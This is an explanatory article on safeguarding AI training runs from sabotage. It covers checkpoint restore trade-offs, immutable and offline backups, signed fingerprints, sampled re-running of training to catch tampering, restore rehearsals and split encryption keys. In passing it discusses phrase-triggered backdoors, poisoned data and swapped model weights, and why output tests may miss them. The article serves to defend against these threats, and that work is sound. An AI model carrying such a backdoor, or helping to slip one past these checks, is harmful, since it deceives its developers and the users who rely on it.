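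The second step involves a trade-off, because every extra day the team goes back costs about $786,000 on 16,384 accelerators. Suppose investigators have a recent checkpoint that may be corrupt and one from a week earlier that is certainly clean. If the team restores the older one, it loses seven days of training. Restoring the newer one avoids that loss if the checkpoint is clean. If it is corrupt and the team again takes 21 days to notice, the team loses those 21 days plus the extra week, or 28 days in total. The older checkpoint is therefore the better choice if the chance of corruption is above 7/28, or 25%.

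Evaluations come last because they provide the weakest evidence that a model is intact. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automatic tests at every checkpoint, which gives investigators earlier scores to compare. But they think testing only a model's answers is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase. Examining the weights directly can sometimes reveal one, though this is harder and more expensive for a large model.

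### What to save besides the weights

Besides the weights and optimizer state, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the step counter, the position in the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment, and the state of the random number generators as parts of a checkpoint. Meta records its position in the training data after every step so that the model doesn't skip or repeat any data.

When a model learns by acting as an agent, its working environment also needs to be saved, because a machine may fail when the agent is halfway through a task, with files open and programs running. *Belayer* (2026) saves this environment during the pauses when the model is writing its next response, so saving rarely delays the task.

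These records are enough to resume training after an accident. To investigate sabotage, a team also needs:

- the exact code, settings and library versions
- a fingerprint of every training data file, since a record of the position in a file is no help if someone has changed the file
- the loss and test scores for each checkpoint
- login records and a list of which machine held which weights
- the keys and accounts needed to open the backups.

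The most complete record would include the weights, gradients and data for every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne say this would probably create major storage problems. For a trillion-parameter model with a 14 TB checkpoint and a 20-second step, the weights and optimizer state alone would take up about 60,000 TB a day. Saving only occasional checkpoints, along with the random seeds and the order of the data, takes much less storage and still makes it possible to recalculate the steps in between when needed.

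### Immutable and offline backups

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in immutable storage, which locks files until a set date. They also recommend keeping copies in several places and regularly checking the files' fingerprints. Immutable storage suits checkpoints equally well, because nobody needs to edit a finished checkpoint.

A lock protects a checkpoint only until its set date. If the lock lasts 14 days, an intruder who has been in the system for a month can delete every checkpoint older than 14 days. A lock prevents deletion but not silent corruption, since it keeps corrupt checkpoints as well as clean ones. The owner can't delete a locked copy either, and must pay to store anything saved by mistake until the lock expires.

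A lock depends on the storage system to enforce it, so someone who can reach the disks or exploit a flaw in the storage software may still be able to destroy the copy. An offline backup, such as a drive in a safe, avoids this risk because it has no network connection. But somebody has to connect the drive to update it, and malware could attack it then. If staff alternate between two drives, one is always disconnected. An offline copy also goes out of date, so it works best for finished weights and one checkpoint a week, with locked storage for more recent checkpoints.

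A company with one small fine-tuned model needs much less than this. An offline copy of the weights, data and code would cover most of its risk and would cost far less than the $75,000 or more that Clark estimates for rebuilding such a model.

### What a signature proves

A checksum, or fingerprint, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. If the program uses a modern cryptographic method, changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different number. An owner who records the fingerprint of a model's weights can check years later whether the file has changed. The record has to be kept where an attacker can't edit it, or the attacker could replace both the file and its fingerprint.

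A digital signature solves part of this problem. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An attacker can still replace the weights, but can't produce a valid signature for the new ones without the private key. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against attackers who swap a model for a poisoned version. They also want operators to check regularly that the running model matches its recorded fingerprint. If that check covers the weights in the accelerator's memory as well as the file on disk, it could also catch a bit flipped by Rowhammer.

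However, as with a package's attestation, a valid signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, not that the training was sound. Fingerprints also can't protect a model during training, because its weights are supposed to change at every step.

Signatures help investigators date checkpoints after sabotage. If an independent service timestamps each signature, investigators can show that a checkpoint existed before the attacker got in and hasn't changed since. The date on the file is much weaker evidence because an intruder can edit it.

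### Repeating the calculation

A developer can check whether training itself was sound by repeating some of it. Salpekar and colleagues describe a version of Meta's training program that always gives the same result on a healthy machine. It uses the same data in the same order and switches off some fast methods whose results can vary slightly. Meta runs it on many servers and compares the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is probably faulty.

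Meta designed this test to find bad chips. It would miss malware that had infected every server in the same way, because all the servers would give the same wrong answer. To detect sabotage, at least one of the machines needs its own accounts and a separately obtained copy of the software. The training data also needs checking, since repeating a calculation on poisoned data gives the same corrupted result.

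A developer can't afford to repeat a whole large run, but could check a sample. A 54-day run with a checkpoint every 19 minutes has about 4,000 stretches of training between checkpoints. Repeating 40 of them takes about 1% of the original computing. If an attacker interfered with 5% of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If the attacker interfered with only one stretch, the chance is about 1%. The developer should pick the stretches at random after the checkpoints have been saved, so that an attacker can't know which ones to leave alone.

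The separate cluster can be smaller than the original. If it worked as efficiently, a cluster of 1,024 accelerators could repeat a 19-minute stretch from a 16,384-accelerator run in about five hours, and all 40 stretches in a little over eight days. But using a different number of chips changes the rounding, so the developer would have to accept small differences, and an attacker might be able to hide a change among them. Banerjee and Aarne say that making large training runs repeatable enough to audit still needs research.

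### How restores go in practice

Restoring a training run takes longer than the storage speed suggests, and it often fails. Across 20 restarts on Lablup's cluster, loading took 33 minutes on average, and the machines read data at only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed. Automatic restarts succeeded in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, and manual recovery succeeded one time in eight. These are small samples from one cluster, and restarting could not have fixed some of the faults.

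Small tests can miss problems that appear only at scale. The same cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. At Meta, setting up connections between accelerators took 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A company that has restored its model on a few spare machines knows that the copy is complete, but not how long a full restart will take.

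Companies rehearse some failures. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test a program meant to find the machine responsible, and the program identified the right one 97.8% of the time. But those faults made training hang, which is easy to notice. Neither Meta's test nor Lablup's records involved an intruder who had deleted backups, stolen passwords or altered the software.

A useful rehearsal of recovery from an attack would start with empty machines and the locked or offline copy, and use only the accounts and keys stored with that copy. Backups can depend on something the attacker has destroyed, as they did at Maersk. For a model still in training, the team should also train for a few hundred steps from an old checkpoint and compare the loss with the original record, because a file can load without an error and still lack something that training needs.

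### Keeping many copies without losing one to a thief

A long series of checkpoints gives thieves more files to steal. They need only one good copy, and a checkpoint from the last week of training may be almost as valuable as the finished model. But the number of storage locations matters more than the number of files, so ninety checkpoints in one well-guarded store are probably easier to protect than three copies in three offices.

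If the backups are encrypted, the developer has to protect the key from both theft and loss. Splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, reduces both risks. The table compares this with keeping a single key, assuming that the single key and each share independently have a 1% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost.

| | Thief gets the key | Owner loses the key |
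|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 5% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The benefit depends on keeping the shares apart, so that no single account or laptop can reach all three.
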